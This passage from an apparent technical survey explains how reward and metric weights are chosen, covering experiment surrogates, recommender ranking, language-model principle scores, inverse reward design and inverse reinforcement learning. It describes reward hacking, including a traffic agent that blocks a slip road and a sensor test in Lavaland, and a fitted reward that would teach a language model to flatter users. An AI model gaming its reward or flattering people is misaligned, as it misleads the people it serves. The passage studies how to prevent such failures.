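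Chance differences between the treated and control groups can also bias weights learned from experiments. Suppose a change on the invented site has no effect, but 51% of the treated group happen to have free time, compared with 50% of the control group. The treated group will watch 0.08 hours more and have a subscription rate 0.4 percentage points higher, which is again a ratio of +5. The correlation between people therefore reappears in the experiments. If chance differences cause as much of the variation in measured hours as real effects do, a simple regression across experiments gives a weight of (−2 + 5)/2 = +1.5, which has the wrong sign. Running more experiments of the same size wouldn't correct this.

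Larger experiments would weaken the false link between hours and subscriptions, because chance differences shrink as groups grow. Another remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and measure the effect on hours in one half and on subscriptions in the other. The real effects are the same in both halves, but the chance differences are unrelated, so they no longer create a false link.

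A company that weights early signals using experiments alone needs at least as many long-running experiments as signals, so 20 signals require at least 20 experiments. Many companies have too few relevant ones. Sigerson and colleagues also report that the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself, is often hard to improve on.

### Weights for judging a change

Companies often call the result they ultimately care about, such as how many people use the service each day, their north star. Its early value usually changes too little in a short experiment for anyone to tell a real effect from noise. Google's answer, which dates from 2023, was to combine it with more responsive signals. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, score each change to a large recommender system with

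Z = ω₁X₁ + ω₂X₂ + … + ωₘXₘ

where each X is the percentage change in one early signal, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. A good set of weights should do well on two counts. One is sensitivity, the share of past experiments in which Z showed a statistically significant effect. The other is the correlation between Z and the later effect on the north star. Signals that are good on one count tend to be poor on the other, so the program searches for sets of weights that can't improve on either without getting worse on the other. People then choose one of those sets.

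Zito and colleagues fitted the weights to about 300 experiments and tested them on more than 500 that ran over the next six months. The weighted score was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early north star. It detected 72% of the experiments that had a significant later effect on the north star, while the early north star detected about 40%. The score never showed a significant effect in the wrong direction in this test, and did so in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

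The target, daily active users, was a recorded outcome but not a very distant one. Each experiment lasted 30 days, and the "long-term" value was the average over the last seven. A reversal like the one at Facebook, which appeared some time between one month and two years, would not show up. The correlation also uses measured effects, so the problem described above can affect it, and Zito and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate correlated noise from correlated effects. They make no causal claim for the weights and refit them every five or six months.

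Netflix has since tested decision rules more directly. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the north star would have gained in total if the company had used a given rule to decide all its past experiments. A naive estimate is too high because versions win partly by luck. The simulated results of the greedy heart policy had a similar problem. Chou and colleagues avoid this bias by using some of each experiment's users to choose the winner and the rest to measure its benefit. They estimate that a new rule would have raised the total gain from 123 past experiments by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

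There may be no single correct set of weights even for one company and one goal. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers experiments that measure both a surrogate and the north star, and derives approximately optimal weights for deciding whether to launch a change:

weights ∝ (Σ + (1 + z²) · 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ describes how the true effects vary across past experiments, and Γ describes how closely the effects on each measurement follow the effects on the north star. Ω is the variation between individual users, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the threshold for statistical significance. As n grows, the term with Ω approaches zero and all the weight moves to the north star.

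With the values Chou uses in simulations, the surrogate gets 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 users and 11% when each has 20,000. Even at 11%, it has slightly more influence on the score than the north star does, because its effects are typically ten times as large in these units. The company's goal is the same in both cases. The weights differ because they reflect how well each quantity can be measured as well as how much it matters, so they are not a statement of what Netflix values.

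### Weights for choosing what to show

Google and Netflix use their weights to score changes to a whole service. A recommender system also needs a reward for each individual decision, such as which video to show a particular user. Many use a weighted sum of predictions about whether the user will take actions such as liking the video, sharing it or closing the app.

Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, fit the weights in such a sum by treating the choice of weights as the decision. On a short-video platform with nine predicted behaviours, they gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights for three weeks and recorded what happened. To estimate how well a new set of weights a would do, they took an average over those users:

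estimated value = Σ ρᵢrᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

Here rᵢ is the result for user i, and ρᵢ is larger the closer that user's random weights were to a, with a correction for how often the experiment used such weights. Counting only very close matches makes the estimate noisy because it depends on few users, while including more distant ones makes it more stable but means it partly describes other weights. The program therefore maximises a lower bound on the value instead of the estimate itself, which stops it from choosing weights that look good only because few users had similar ones.

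Because the weights were random, free time and other differences between users can't confound the results. But the north star was too noisy to use as the target. With retention as the outcome, the margin of error included improvements of up to 300%, more than any change of weights could plausibly achieve. Jeunen and colleagues instead targeted a learned reward, a combination of signals fitted to past experiments to detect effects on the north star as reliably as possible. They then tested the new weights against the existing ones for two weeks on two platforms. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the change in each outcome.

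| Result | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The learned reward rose on both platforms, as expected, because the program was maximising it. Retention clearly rose only on platform B. All four rows show recorded behaviour rather than opinions, but retention here means that people come back the next day, which is very different from being satisfied after a year.

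YouTube's Learned Ranking Function goes further and drops the fixed weighted sum for its main goal. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, train a small neural network to estimate how much satisfaction a user will get from the whole platform after clicking a video, and how much if the user leaves the list without clicking. The difference is the video's lift. Like life-years gained, lift compares an action with what would have happened without it. The system ranks videos by

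p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

where both probabilities apply to the moment when the user looks at that video. Suppose video A has a 30% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the user leave, and a lift of 2. Video B has a 10% chance of each and a lift of 4. Multiplying the chance of a click by lift would put A first, with 0.6 against 0.4. The formula puts B first, with 2 against 1.5. This is the better order, because most users who skip B will go on to see A: the expected lift is 0.88 with B first and 0.84 with A first.

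In live tests, a simpler version based on the chance of a click raised YouTube's main satisfaction measure by 0.21% compared with the previous hand-designed formula, and the full ranking formula added another 0.66%. In the most informative test, Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero. Satisfaction from recommendations on the page where people watch videos rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. The altered system counted satisfaction that users would have found elsewhere on the site as a gain.

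Secondary goals still have weights, but the system updates them continually. As in the kidney points system of Farias and colleagues, people set minimums and a computer works out the weights. Here the minimums are correlations between the ranking score and secondary results, and the program finds the weights that meet them with the least disturbance to the main goal. Updating the weights this way made the trade-offs more stable. A change to the model's design shifted one secondary measure by 13.15% under fixed weights but by only 1.46% under the updated ones.

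The program calculates the correlations on videos that the system moved to the top at random, because otherwise the records would cover only users' responses to videos that the existing ranking already favoured. The target is the company's own measure of a user's satisfaction with what they watch, added up over their later visits. The system trains on data from the past few days, so "long-term" can't mean a year here either.

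### Principles and rubrics in language models

Developers of language models have a similar weighting problem when they score each answer on several principles and train the model to raise the combined score. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) used the judgements of an existing language model to train a separate scoring model for each principle, such as factuality, empathy or avoiding toxicity. Williams combined the scores in several ways, including a weighted sum whose weights came from a logistic regression on human choices between pairs of answers.

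The target was therefore what raters preferred, and no later result showed whether an answer had helped anyone. The principle on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, was the only one to get a negative weight, because the answers that people preferred were more sycophantic than those they rejected. A model trained with the fitted weights would learn to flatter. Williams notes that a developer can set this weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new judgements. This makes the score slightly worse at predicting the raters' choices, but may bring it closer to what the developer wants.

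Other methods adjust weights during training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and with clear steps. Simple rules checked each answer on all three, so the targets were neither raters' preferences nor distant outcomes. In one method, people choose the weights, and the program increases the whole reward whenever the model's results improve on the best trade-offs so far. With one training algorithm and weights that favoured accuracy, this raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens (word fragments). With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%.

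When nobody has stated a preference, a second method shifts weight towards the objectives whose improvement contributes most to the model's overall progress. These weights depend on what the model can still learn, so they change during training. They can make training more efficient, but they don't measure how much accuracy a user would give up for a shorter answer.

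## Treating a written reward as evidence: inverse reward design

Survival records and experiments show what happened after past decisions. A robot entering a place for the first time has no such records, but it has a reward that its designer wrote. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat that reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it.

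The method starts from how people write rewards. A designer tries some weights, watches what the robot does in a few test situations, and changes the weights until the behaviour looks right. The final weights show what the designer wants in those situations, but they may be wrong in others. In the main example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward contains no penalty for lava. A robot that maximises this reward may drive straight into any lava it later comes across.

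### Working backwards from the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first describe the designer's task, which has four parts: the true reward, a model of the training world, a set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and a model of what the robot would do in that world with each proxy. The designer looks for the proxy that makes the robot's behaviour score highest on the true reward. This resembles the optimal reward problem, except that the designer, not the program, has limited abilities.

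Inverse reward design runs this task backwards. It takes the proxy that the designer wrote and works out which true rewards would make that choice likely:

P(proxy | true) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces)

The behaviour is what the robot would do in the training world. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and has nothing to do with the β that kidney exchanges use for hard-to-match patients. If β is 0, the designer picks a proxy at random. If β is very large, the designer almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each true reward once the proxy is known:

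P(true | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true) × P(true)

P(true) is the prior, the probability that each candidate had beforehand.

Suppose a path's features are its numbers of steps, grass squares and lava squares. The training world has a short route across grass, with features (2, 1, 0), and a long route that avoids the grass, with features (4, 0, 0). There are three candidates for the true weights, all equally likely at first, and β is 1. The designer can write any of the three and writes the first.

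| Candidate weights | Short route | Long route | Route the robot takes | P(designer writes the first) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: (−1, −3, 0) | −5 | −4 | Long | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Second: (−1, −3, −10) | −5 | −4 | Long | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Third: (−1, −1, 0) | −3 | −4 | Short | 0.21 | 0.20 |

If the third candidate is the true reward, writing the first or the second leads to the long route, worth −4, and writing the third leads to the short route, worth −3. The probability that the designer writes the first is therefore e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻³), or 0.21. If either of the other candidates is the true reward, the short route is worth −5, and the probability that the designer writes the first is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵), or 0.42. Dividing the probability for each candidate by the sum for all three gives the posterior.

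The written reward has provided some evidence about grass, since the candidates with the heavier penalty now have a combined probability of 0.80. It has provided no evidence about lava, because the first two candidates started out equal and are still equal, even though the designer wrote a weight of zero for lava. With a more skilful designer (β = 5), the third candidate falls below 1%, but the first two remain tied at almost 50% each.

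### The normalising constant

The sum under each fraction is the normalising constant. Without it, each of the three candidates would keep a probability of one third, because the long route is worth −4 under all of them. The evidence comes from comparing the chosen proxy with the others the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a parallel with ordinary speech, where a listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

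The constant is quick to calculate with three proxies, but with continuous weights it is an integral over every proxy the designer might have written, and evaluating each one requires working out the robot's best plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first draws a limited number of proxies at random and adds up their values. It worked better when the sum also included the candidate under consideration.

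The second approximation adds up the values of all possible paths through the training world instead of all possible proxies. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The computer works out what the robot would do in the training world with the written reward, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers the weights from those demonstrations. In the example the posterior becomes 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, which is close to the exact answer.

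### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to act on these probabilities. Suppose it enters a new world with two routes to the target. The direct route crosses a square of lava and has features (2, 0, 1), while the detour takes seven steps and has features (7, 0, 0).

| Weights | Lava route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | −2 | −7 |
| Second candidate | −12 | −7 |
| Third candidate | −2 | −7 |
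| Average over the posterior | −6 | −7 |
| Worst case | −12 | −7 |

A robot that follows the written reward takes the lava route. So does one that maximises the average reward, which is the same as planning with the average weights and ignoring their uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The robot samples several sets of weights from the posterior, scores each path under the set that gives it the lowest score, and picks the path with the highest of these scores, which in this example is the detour.

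The robot avoids the lava only because the list of candidates includes a heavy penalty for it. If the prior ruled that penalty out, the posterior would have no such penalty either. The list could equally include a candidate with a weight of +10 for lava, and the written reward would provide no evidence against it either. A worst-case planner ignores such good possibilities, so it avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

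A less obvious problem with worst-case planning is that its answer depends on where the scale starts. If we measure both routes relative to the lava route, the lava route scores 0 under every candidate. The detour then has features (5, 0, −1) and scores −5, +5 and −5. Its worst score is −5, so the same rule now sends the robot through the lava, even though the routes and weights haven't changed. Comparing average scores avoids this problem, because moving the starting point changes both averages by the same amount.

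A worst-case planner therefore needs a reference point. If the starting position is assigned zero reward, the robot tends to stay put when the weights are very uncertain. If the average features from the training world are assigned zero reward, it tends to repeat what it would have done there. The second option did best in the preliminary tests, probably because the test worlds were so similar to the training world that a familiar kind of path was usually available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

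Taking the worst case separately for each step was also much safer than taking it for the whole path. The whole-path method needs a single set of weights that is the worst for every kind of terrain at once, and a limited random sample may not contain one. When each step is judged separately, it's enough for one set in the sample to penalise lava and another to penalise grass.

### Lavaland

The experiments took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid with a target, dirt, grass and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared a robot that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning with one that took the written reward literally, and measured the share of runs in which each entered a lava square.

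In the first test, each terrain, including lava, had its own feature, but the training map had no lava. The second test imitated reward hacking, in which a program finds a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. Rewards based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the worst-case planner went only to squares that both sensors identified as the target.

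The other two tests were harder because no feature identified lava. Instead, each square had 50 numerical features that varied with the terrain. In one test, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, with values of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the other, they trained a classifier to recognise those three terrains and assigned the same values to its outputs.

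In the first two tests, the robot with inverse reward design entered lava far less often than the robot that took the written reward literally, and the version with 50 raw numbers gave similar results. Both robots did worse with the classifier. It had labels for only three terrains, so it had to give lava one of them, and it had a good chance of labeling at least one lava square as the target.

These results show that the method can detect unfamiliar terrain, but not how much its caution reduces performance on the task. A robot that never moved would also avoid all the lava. The tests also didn't use rewards written by people. In the first two, the researchers picked the written reward at random, so the experiments don't test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

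Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list further limits. The method assumes a linear reward and works only if some candidate is close to the true one. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, for example, probably no weighted sum of them would express what the designer wants. The inference also requires repeatedly solving a planning problem, which is slow in a complicated world. Finally, the formula treats a designer's mistakes as independent, although a designer who forgets about lava in one test will probably forget it in every test.

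### One reward for each environment

Designers often have trouble finding weights that work in several situations at once, because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one room may spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. They then combine the rewards by multiplying their likelihoods:

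P(true | all proxies) ∝ P(proxy₁ | true, world₁) × … × P(proxyₙ | true, worldₙ) × P(true)

The product is correct if each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment.

Suppose the designer in the example above also sees a second environment, the world with the lava route and the detour, and writes the second candidate for it. This choice has a probability of 0.99 if the second candidate is the true reward and 0.003 if either of the others is, so the second candidate's posterior probability rises from 0.40 to more than 0.99.

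Ratner and colleagues tested the idea with people they recruited on Mechanical Turk. In one study, 30 people set weights with sliders for five grid worlds, and in another, 60 people did so for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried writing one reward for all the environments and also a separate reward for each. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the gap between the best possible true reward and the true reward the robot earned. These robots planned with the average weights rather than the worst case.

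Part of the improvement might have come from the inference instead of the separate rewards. To check this, Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single rewards. That reduced regret in the grid worlds, but the separate rewards still did better.

In further studies, the method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. Both methods were easy to use with only two features and about equally hard with all five. The method clearly saved time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. In easy environments, where many different weights produced the right path, people finished sooner, but their answers gave less information about the true weights, and regret in new environments was higher.

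In all these studies, the screen showed participants the path the robot should take, and they had to find weights that produced it. This made it possible to measure regret exactly. But real designers must also decide what the robot should do, and the studies don't show whether separate rewards make that easier.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

A designer who writes one final reward shows which behaviour is best in the training world, but not how the others compare. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that books flights. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks a $7 non-stop flight. She would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but this never came up, so the program later books her on an overnight flight. The paper's method asks her to choose between two rewards, one that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks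 an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but her choice of the second reward shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

The program chooses each question to give as much information as possible about the true reward, averaged over Alice's possible answers. It can offer her a short list of complete rewards, or fix most of the weights and ask her to set one or a few. After each answer, it updates the probabilities with the inverse reward design formula. Because the list is short, the normalising constant is a sum of only a few terms.

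Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight choices and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects, and measured regret in 100 new environments. Choosing from the full set of rewards was more informative at first, but short lists did better after as few as five questions, even when the program picked the lists at random. Selecting the questions carefully improved the results further.

Another test used true rewards that depended on combinations of features, while the questions offered only weighted sums. The program still learned these rewards well if its candidates included such combinations. If its candidates included only weighted sums, its posterior became very narrow but its regret was high, so a narrow posterior does not show that the weights are right.

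These tests simulated the designers with the same formula and β as the inference. Real people may make other kinds of mistakes, so the results are probably optimistic. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that never occurs in training, because rewards that differ only in that weight lead to the same behaviour there. For example, no question about a world without lava can separate the first two candidates.

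He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, address part of this problem by selecting environments instead of rewards. Their program proposes the environment in which a new reward from the designer should reduce the uncertainty most. They tested it on a simulated car that had to change lanes among other vehicles and traffic cones, using a reward with six features. Fourteen robotics experts from their institution each wrote rewards over four rounds. The proposed environments led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than random environments or those that looked most difficult. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a fairly empty road where the current weights caused a crash.

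This can reveal a combination of circumstances that a designer overlooked, but the program can only propose environments that its simulator can generate. If the simulator doesn't include lava, for example, the designer will never be shown an environment that contains it. The search also takes a lot of computation, because the program must find a plan for every sampled set of weights in every environment it considers.

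### If the written reward never worked

All these methods assume that the designer's reward led to good behaviour somewhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that this is false in the four simulations it uses. In one, a program controls self-driving cars on a motorway and receives a reward for the average speed of traffic. It learns to block the slip road so that no other cars can join. Inverse reward design would take this behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted.

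Their alternative keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction. In each round, the computer trains a policy on the current reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. If the written reward already matched the person's preference, training keeps the correction close to zero. If it didn't, training mostly lowers the reward of the worse behaviour, because written rewards usually go wrong by scoring undesirable behaviour too highly.

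In simulations of traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and tomato watering, this method matched or beat every rival given the same number of comparisons. But the rivals didn't include inverse reward design, and a computer generated the comparisons from the true reward. In the insulin simulation, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, make a more basic objection. They describe a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor who has confused the two. They prove that no reward can both look right to the supervisor and make the machine do what the supervisor wants. In such cases, inverse reward design has no single true reward to find.

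However, the proof depends on what the reward scores. In their example, the machine can't act after it reaches an end state, so the reward has to be for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, the reward would still work after the mix-up, because the machine would press whichever switch leads there. This is again Dickerson and Sandholm's distinction between ends and means: a designer's false beliefs do more damage to a reward for means, and most rewards for individual decisions are at least partly for means.

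More recent work on worst-case planning does without a posterior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a correlation of r with the written one on the situations that a reference policy visits. They show that planning for the worst of these rewards means maximising

r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(D − E²)

E is the policy's average written reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. D measures how far the policy's behaviour is from the reference policy's. Suppose r is 0.6. A policy with E = 2 and D = 5 scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A policy with E = 3 and D = 13 has a higher written reward but scores only 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, so the planner chooses the first, more cautious policy. If r is 1, the penalty is zero and the planner ranks policies by written reward alone.

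In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case results than those from an earlier method with a similar penalty for distance from the reference policy. A version of their method for linear rewards also shows which weights would do the most harm. The reference policy has the same role as the training world in inverse reward design, because the written reward counts as evidence only in the states that policy reaches. If the reference policy is past practice, the penalty keeps the new policy close to past practice, including its mistakes.

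### Combining written rewards with outcome records

Unlike fitting weights to outcomes, inverse reward design uses no record of what happened to anyone, and it returns a range of weights with a probability for each instead of one best estimate. Shi and Knox also keep a range, but each answer to their questions rules some weights out completely, while inverse reward design only makes them less likely. Their questions describe imaginary results, so they can also ask about lava directly without building a world that contains it, once somebody has thought of lava as a feature.

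Without outcome records, inverse reward design depends on the designer's judgement. Suppose a hospital adjusts the weights of a hand-written score until the score picks the patients its doctors would have picked. Inverse reward design will then infer weights that explain the doctors' choices, even if other choices would have saved more life-years. Survival records could correct this where they exist, and a written reward could provide some evidence about goals that the records don't cover.

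In inverse reward design, doubling every true weight has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β, which represents the designer's skill, so the method can't tell that skill apart from how much the designer cares. Weights fitted to survival records are in life-years, a common unit that could set the scale.

The designers would also have to separate forecasts from value judgements. Suppose a committee gives past organ donors extra points out of gratitude, and the records show that these patients gain no more years of life than others. The records do not contradict the committee's decision, but a formula that treats both as estimates of the same weight would shrink the bonus.

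The usual way to combine two sources is to multiply their likelihoods, as Ratner and colleagues do with separate rewards. This requires the sources' errors to be independent, so it would count the same evidence twice if the committee had studied the survival records before writing its score. It also goes wrong when one source is mistaken. Suppose the weight is estimated at about 2 from the written reward and about 6 from the records, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying the likelihoods gives a weight of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.35. This estimate is more precise than either original estimate, but it differs from each by four times that estimate's standard deviation.

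In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue that a conflict like this should make a program less certain. They give the example of an assistant whose owner asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest. The options range from $1 for nine hours to $9 for one hour. The assistant should consider every trade-off between the two extremes, including those that favour the flights in the middle, and ask before it books. They also think a good way of combining sources allows for the possibility that one is right about some features and the other about the rest.

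Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method looks for rewards that would explain behaviour in between the behaviours the two sources lead to. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the resulting rewards should too, or the program would be too uncertain to do anything useful. They acknowledge that this is risky if both sources are wrong in the same way. That could easily happen in a hospital where the same doctors wrote the score and chose the patients whose survival is on record. They tested the method only in a simple simulated environment, with two rewards as the inputs. A hospital would first have to turn its survival records into a reward, and any confounding in the records would carry over into that reward.

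## Inferring weights from past decisions

Hospitals often have records of which patients their doctors treated, but not of how long those patients lived. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such records to look for reward weights under which the doctors' decisions are optimal or nearly optimal.

A program could also copy people's past decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give three reasons to infer a reward instead: the program may need to outperform people, work in new environments, or be interpretable.

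### From choices to weights

A widely used version comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, and described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. In their model, the probability that a driver takes a route is

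P(route) = exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ) / Z

Each f is the route's total for one feature, each w is a weight, and Z is the sum of the same expression over all possible routes. The computer chooses the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. "Maximum entropy" means that the model matches the drivers' average features and adds no further preference for any route.

For one treatment and two patients, the formula becomes

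P(robust) = exp(w_robust) / (exp(w_robust) + exp(w_frail))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with exp(w) in place of p. If the doctors in the example chose the robust patient in 90 of 100 pairs, the best-fitting gap between the weights is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they did so in 99 pairs, the gap is about 4.6. If they always did so, a larger gap would always fit better, and there would be no best answer. The gap measures how consistent the doctors were, not years of life.

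The computer reaches this answer by adjusting the weights until the average features of the choices the model predicts match those of the recorded choices. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the model then performs as well as the people it learned from, whatever weights those people really have. In the hospital example, it also performs no better than the doctors. Treating 90 robust and 10 frail patients, as they did, gains 220 life-years, while treating all the frail ones would gain 400. Because the doctors usually chose robust patients, a program that always picks the type of patient with the higher learned weight would treat 100 robust patients and gain only 200.

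In the taxi study, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected time. Agreement with drivers is the right test for predicting where a taxi will go, but a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors chose well would need a different test.

### Why the weights follow past practice

The formula does not include survival time. If the doctors had chosen the frail patient in 90 pairs, the gap would have been −2.2, even with no change in any patient's prospects. The weights can therefore serve the goal only if the doctors' decisions already served it.

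Decisions also depend on more than goals. Four different hospitals could have produced the same records:

| What the doctors want | What else affects them | Whom they treat |
|---|---|---|
| Most life-years gained | They wrongly believe that frail patients gain only one year | Robust |
| Longest survival after treatment | Their forecasts are correct | Robust |
| Most life-years gained | Regulators penalise hospitals for early deaths after treatment | Robust |
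| Nothing in particular | They do what their predecessors did | Robust |

The first hospital needs better forecasts, the second needs a discussion about its goal, and the third needs different regulation. Inverse reinforcement learning gives all four the same weights. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study, states that the method assumes clinicians' behaviour encodes a coherent reward. This assumption is false for the fourth hospital.

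Missing information causes a similar problem, which is the subject of *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose doctors prefer to operate on frail patients but don't operate on anyone with very low blood pressure, which 90 of the 100 frail patients have. If the records leave out blood pressure, the fitted weights will show a strong preference for robust patients. Researchers have built versions of the method for decision-makers with false beliefs, limited planning or changing goals, but an analyst has to know which of these to allow for.

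### Rewards that fit the same decisions

Even if decision-makers were perfect, their decisions would not be enough to determine the reward. If every option has a reward of zero, all options tie, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell, who introduced the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called the existence of many such solutions degeneracy. To deal with it, they chose the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the largest margin. In the hospital example, if weights must lie between 0 and 1, this method gives robust patients a weight of 1 and frail patients a weight of 0. It rules out the all-zero reward, but the size of the gap between the two weights is set by the limits on them, not by the doctors' decisions.

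*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which rewards remain possible with unlimited data. Two kinds of change to the reward never affect the behaviour of people who choose better options more often but not always, as in the maximum-entropy model. One adds the bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. If people always choose optimally, even more rewards fit their behaviour.

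This uncertainty is harmless as long as nothing changes, because all the remaining rewards have the same best policies. It matters when a program uses the reward in a new setting. Suppose half of treated patients recover and half have complications. A reward of 10 for recovery and −4 for complications averages 3, but so does a reward of −4 for recovery and 10 for complications. If a better drug raises the recovery rate to 90%, treatment is worth 8.6 under the first reward and −2.6 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the chances of each result have changed, the fitted reward could give an action any value.

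That proof lets the reward differ freely for every situation, action and result. A weighted sum of a few features is more constrained because the same weights must apply to every patient. If some patients have a 50% chance of recovery and others 80%, the second reward implies that doctors should be keener to treat the first group, and their decisions can show whether they are. Researchers usually use this kind of variation to reduce uncertainty about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that sufficiently different environments can determine the reward for decision-makers like those in the maximum-entropy model, provided the reward is the same in each. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some uncertainty, and proposes a way to select informative environments.

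The weights also depend on assumptions about how people plan. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) fits rewards to ill workers' choices about whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.90 (a higher factor means that people care more about the future), the estimated reward for staying at home rather than going to work, without seeing a doctor in either case, is 0.18, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero. If the factor is 0.99, the estimate is 0.86 and the interval excludes zero. An analyst could therefore conclude from the same records either that these workers prefer to stay at home or that their preference is unclear.

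The inferred weights also depend on how the model describes a choice. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which start along the same road. Their maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that treats each turn as a separate choice gives the third route a probability of one half and the others one quarter each. If drivers split this way, fitting the turn-by-turn model would give all three routes equal rewards, while fitting the maximum-entropy model would give the third a higher reward.

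### Separating goals from mistakes

Observing people in more environments helps only if the analyst knows how they turn goals into decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They call the link between a person's reward and behaviour a planner, and ask which pairs of planner and reward would produce the observed decisions. For the doctors who always treat robust patients, the possible pairs include these:

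- The doctors want to treat robust patients, and choose well.
- They want to treat frail patients, and always make the worst choice.
- They want nothing, and follow a fixed rule.

All three predict the same decisions for every patient, including future ones, so more records can't distinguish between them. Any reward is consistent with the observed decisions, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce those decisions anyway.

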